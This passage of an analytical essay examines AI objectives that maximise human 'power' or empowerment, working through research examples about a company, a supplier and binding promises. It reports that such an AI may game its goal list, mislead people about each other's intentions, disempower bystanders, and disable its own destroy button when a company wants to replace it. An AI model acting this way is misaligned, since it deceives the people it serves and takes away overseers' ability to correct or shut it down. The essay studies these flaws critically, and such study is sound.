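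But the promise has to be reliable. If the AI carried out the company's choice only 80% of the time, the company would have $\log_2(3 \times 0.8^2) \approx 0.94$ bits, slightly less than with an AI that never signed contracts but reliably carried out the company's other choices.

The measure can also detect the trustee that ignored the company and would buy the custom part unless the AI told it not to. Before the AI appointed it, the company had all three options, or 1.58 bits, and it keeps them if the AI is certain to pass on its orders. To discourage this kind of dependence, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests including in the world model a chance that the robot stops working or becomes corrupted. With a 5% chance that the AI stops working before it can pass on an order, the company's power falls to

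$$\log_2(1 + 2 \times 0.95^2) \approx 1.49 \text{ bits}$$

The AI now has a reason not to appoint the trustee, but the loss is only 0.1 bits, so a modest benefit elsewhere could outweigh it.

### Which goals are on the list

These figures depend on how the designer lists the company's goals. If the supplier stocks twenty standard parts and the designer counts each as a separate goal, the company has 4.39 bits when the AI never signs and 4.46 when it promises to obey. The promise then adds 0.07 bits instead of 0.58, although the custom part is just as useful to the company as before. RR had a similar problem when the designer divided the world into more states.

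*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges that a poorly chosen or manipulated list of goals can distort the result, and suggests treating every possible state as a goal instead. That removes one choice but makes the measure depend on how the model divides the world into states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim the measure is a safe objective by itself, and note that an AI maximising it can game the choice of goals.

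A long list of options can also reduce a person's power, because people make mistakes. The paper assumes that someone picks the right one of $k$ options with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$, where $\beta$ measures how rational they are. With $\beta = 2$ and 22 options, they choose correctly only 26% of the time and have 0.58 bits of power. With six options, they choose correctly 60% of the time and have 1.09 bits, so the robot would offer a short menu. This might help a purchasing manager, but not if the robot leaves out the part they need when it removes sixteen options.

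### The supplier's power

An AI that looked after only the company's power would have no reason to spare the supplier. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to maximise one simulated user's empowerment in grid worlds that also contained a bystander. The assistants could move boxes, which blocked people's paths. In 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the setup, the bystander had less influence than with a reference assistant. Yang and colleagues add that reachability measures can miss such losses, because a bystander may still end up in the same places through others' actions rather than their own.

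Heitzig and Potham's robot counts everyone. It combines the power of all the people affected as follows:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

A higher $\xi$ gives more protection to people with little power. Suppose that $\xi = 1$ and that a buyer and a supplier each have 1 bit of power, so the sum is $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$. If the robot reduces the supplier to 0 bits, the supplier's term rises to 1. The buyer's term stays above 0 however much power the buyer gains, so the total is higher, and therefore worse, than before.

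This could discourage a threat that inaction rollouts barely penalised, such as a contract that cuts off the supplier if it raises its price. Suppose the supplier's possible goals are to keep the customer at the current price and to keep the customer at a higher price. The threat makes the second goal unattainable, which reduces the supplier's power from 1 bit to 0 even if nobody carries out the threat. But if the list of goals also includes losing the customer at the higher price, the threat makes that goal attainable, and the supplier still has 1 bit. The formula treats all goals alike, so an outcome no supplier would want can make up for the loss of one the supplier wants.

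Counting everyone's power doesn't make the robot honest with them either. Heitzig and Potham describe two people who each do better by cooperating if they expect the other to defect. If both have correct beliefs, one defects and is certain to reach their goal, while the other cooperates and has a 1/3 chance. If the robot misleads both into expecting the other to defect, both cooperate and each has a 3/4 chance. The robot prefers this because total power is higher and more equally shared. In a negotiation, it might mislead the company and the supplier about each other's intentions. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs, but the basic objective doesn't include one.

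### A robot that disables its destroy button

The robot in Correction had to disable its off-switch to finish its task. A robot that maximises human power has a different reason to disable its off-switch, which is that people may be able to do less if the robot is switched off.

Heitzig and Potham study a robot that has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either one. In their numerical example, the person can achieve the equivalent of 100 goals with the robot's help and fewer without it. An enabled pause button adds one goal, and enabling both buttons adds two. At each step, the person has a 1% chance of using each button, and the robot's discount factor is 0.99.

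In this example, the robot leaves the pause button enabled unless the person could attain only about one goal without its help. It disables the destroy button even if the person would be almost as capable without the robot, because destruction is permanent. If we ignore pauses, a 1% chance per step means about half of the robot's discounted future comes after its destruction, and the button adds only one goal in return. If the chance is 0.1% per step, the robot enables the destroy button once the person could attain at least about 92 goals alone.

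So the robot lets the person destroy it only when it thinks they probably won't. If a company had decided to replace its AI, the AI would disable the button. The button is meant to protect the company from errors in the AI's estimates, but the AI uses those estimates to decide whether to leave the button enabled.

### Promises based on a mistaken model

A binding promise has a similar weakness. In the proposition about commitments, the robot starts by choosing a policy for every later state, using its current model of the world and of human behaviour. This loses nothing if the model is right, but *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* warns that training could produce a convenient, inaccurate model, particularly of how people behave. For this reason, its general design makes the robot more likely to choose the actions with the highest estimated power, but not certain to. The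 proposition leaves out this precaution and assumes full maximisation.

Suppose the AI has bound itself to carry out whichever of the three choices the company names, and the company then learns that it could buy a reconditioned part. The company could choose among four goals, or 2 bits, if the AI could add this option. It can still choose among three, or 1.58 bits, with an AI bound to the original list. If the AI had instead bound itself to buying the custom part, the company would have no choice. A promise to obey therefore leaves more room for correction than a promise to produce a particular outcome, but it covers only orders that the AI's designers anticipated or that its model included.

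The AI may also misunderstand the orders. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider a system that gives people what they ask for 90% of the time, then swap its responses to the two possible requests. An observer of the swapped system can learn just as much about what people want, but nobody ever gets it. If the AI had promised to respond this way, it would keep its promise perfectly. The company might learn to ask for the standard part when it wanted the custom one, but it would be better off if it could change the promise.

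The company could keep the right to release the AI from its promise to obey. This doesn't make the promise less credible, because the company is the only party relying on it. The proposition allows this, since a fixed policy can include a rule for accepting new instructions. However, the robot would choose such a rule only if its model included the possibility of the company having a good reason to change its mind. The company may therefore have to insist on this right before letting the AI make any binding promises. Once the AI has signed the supplier's contract, a release by the company is no longer enough, because the supplier is relying on the AI's promise too.
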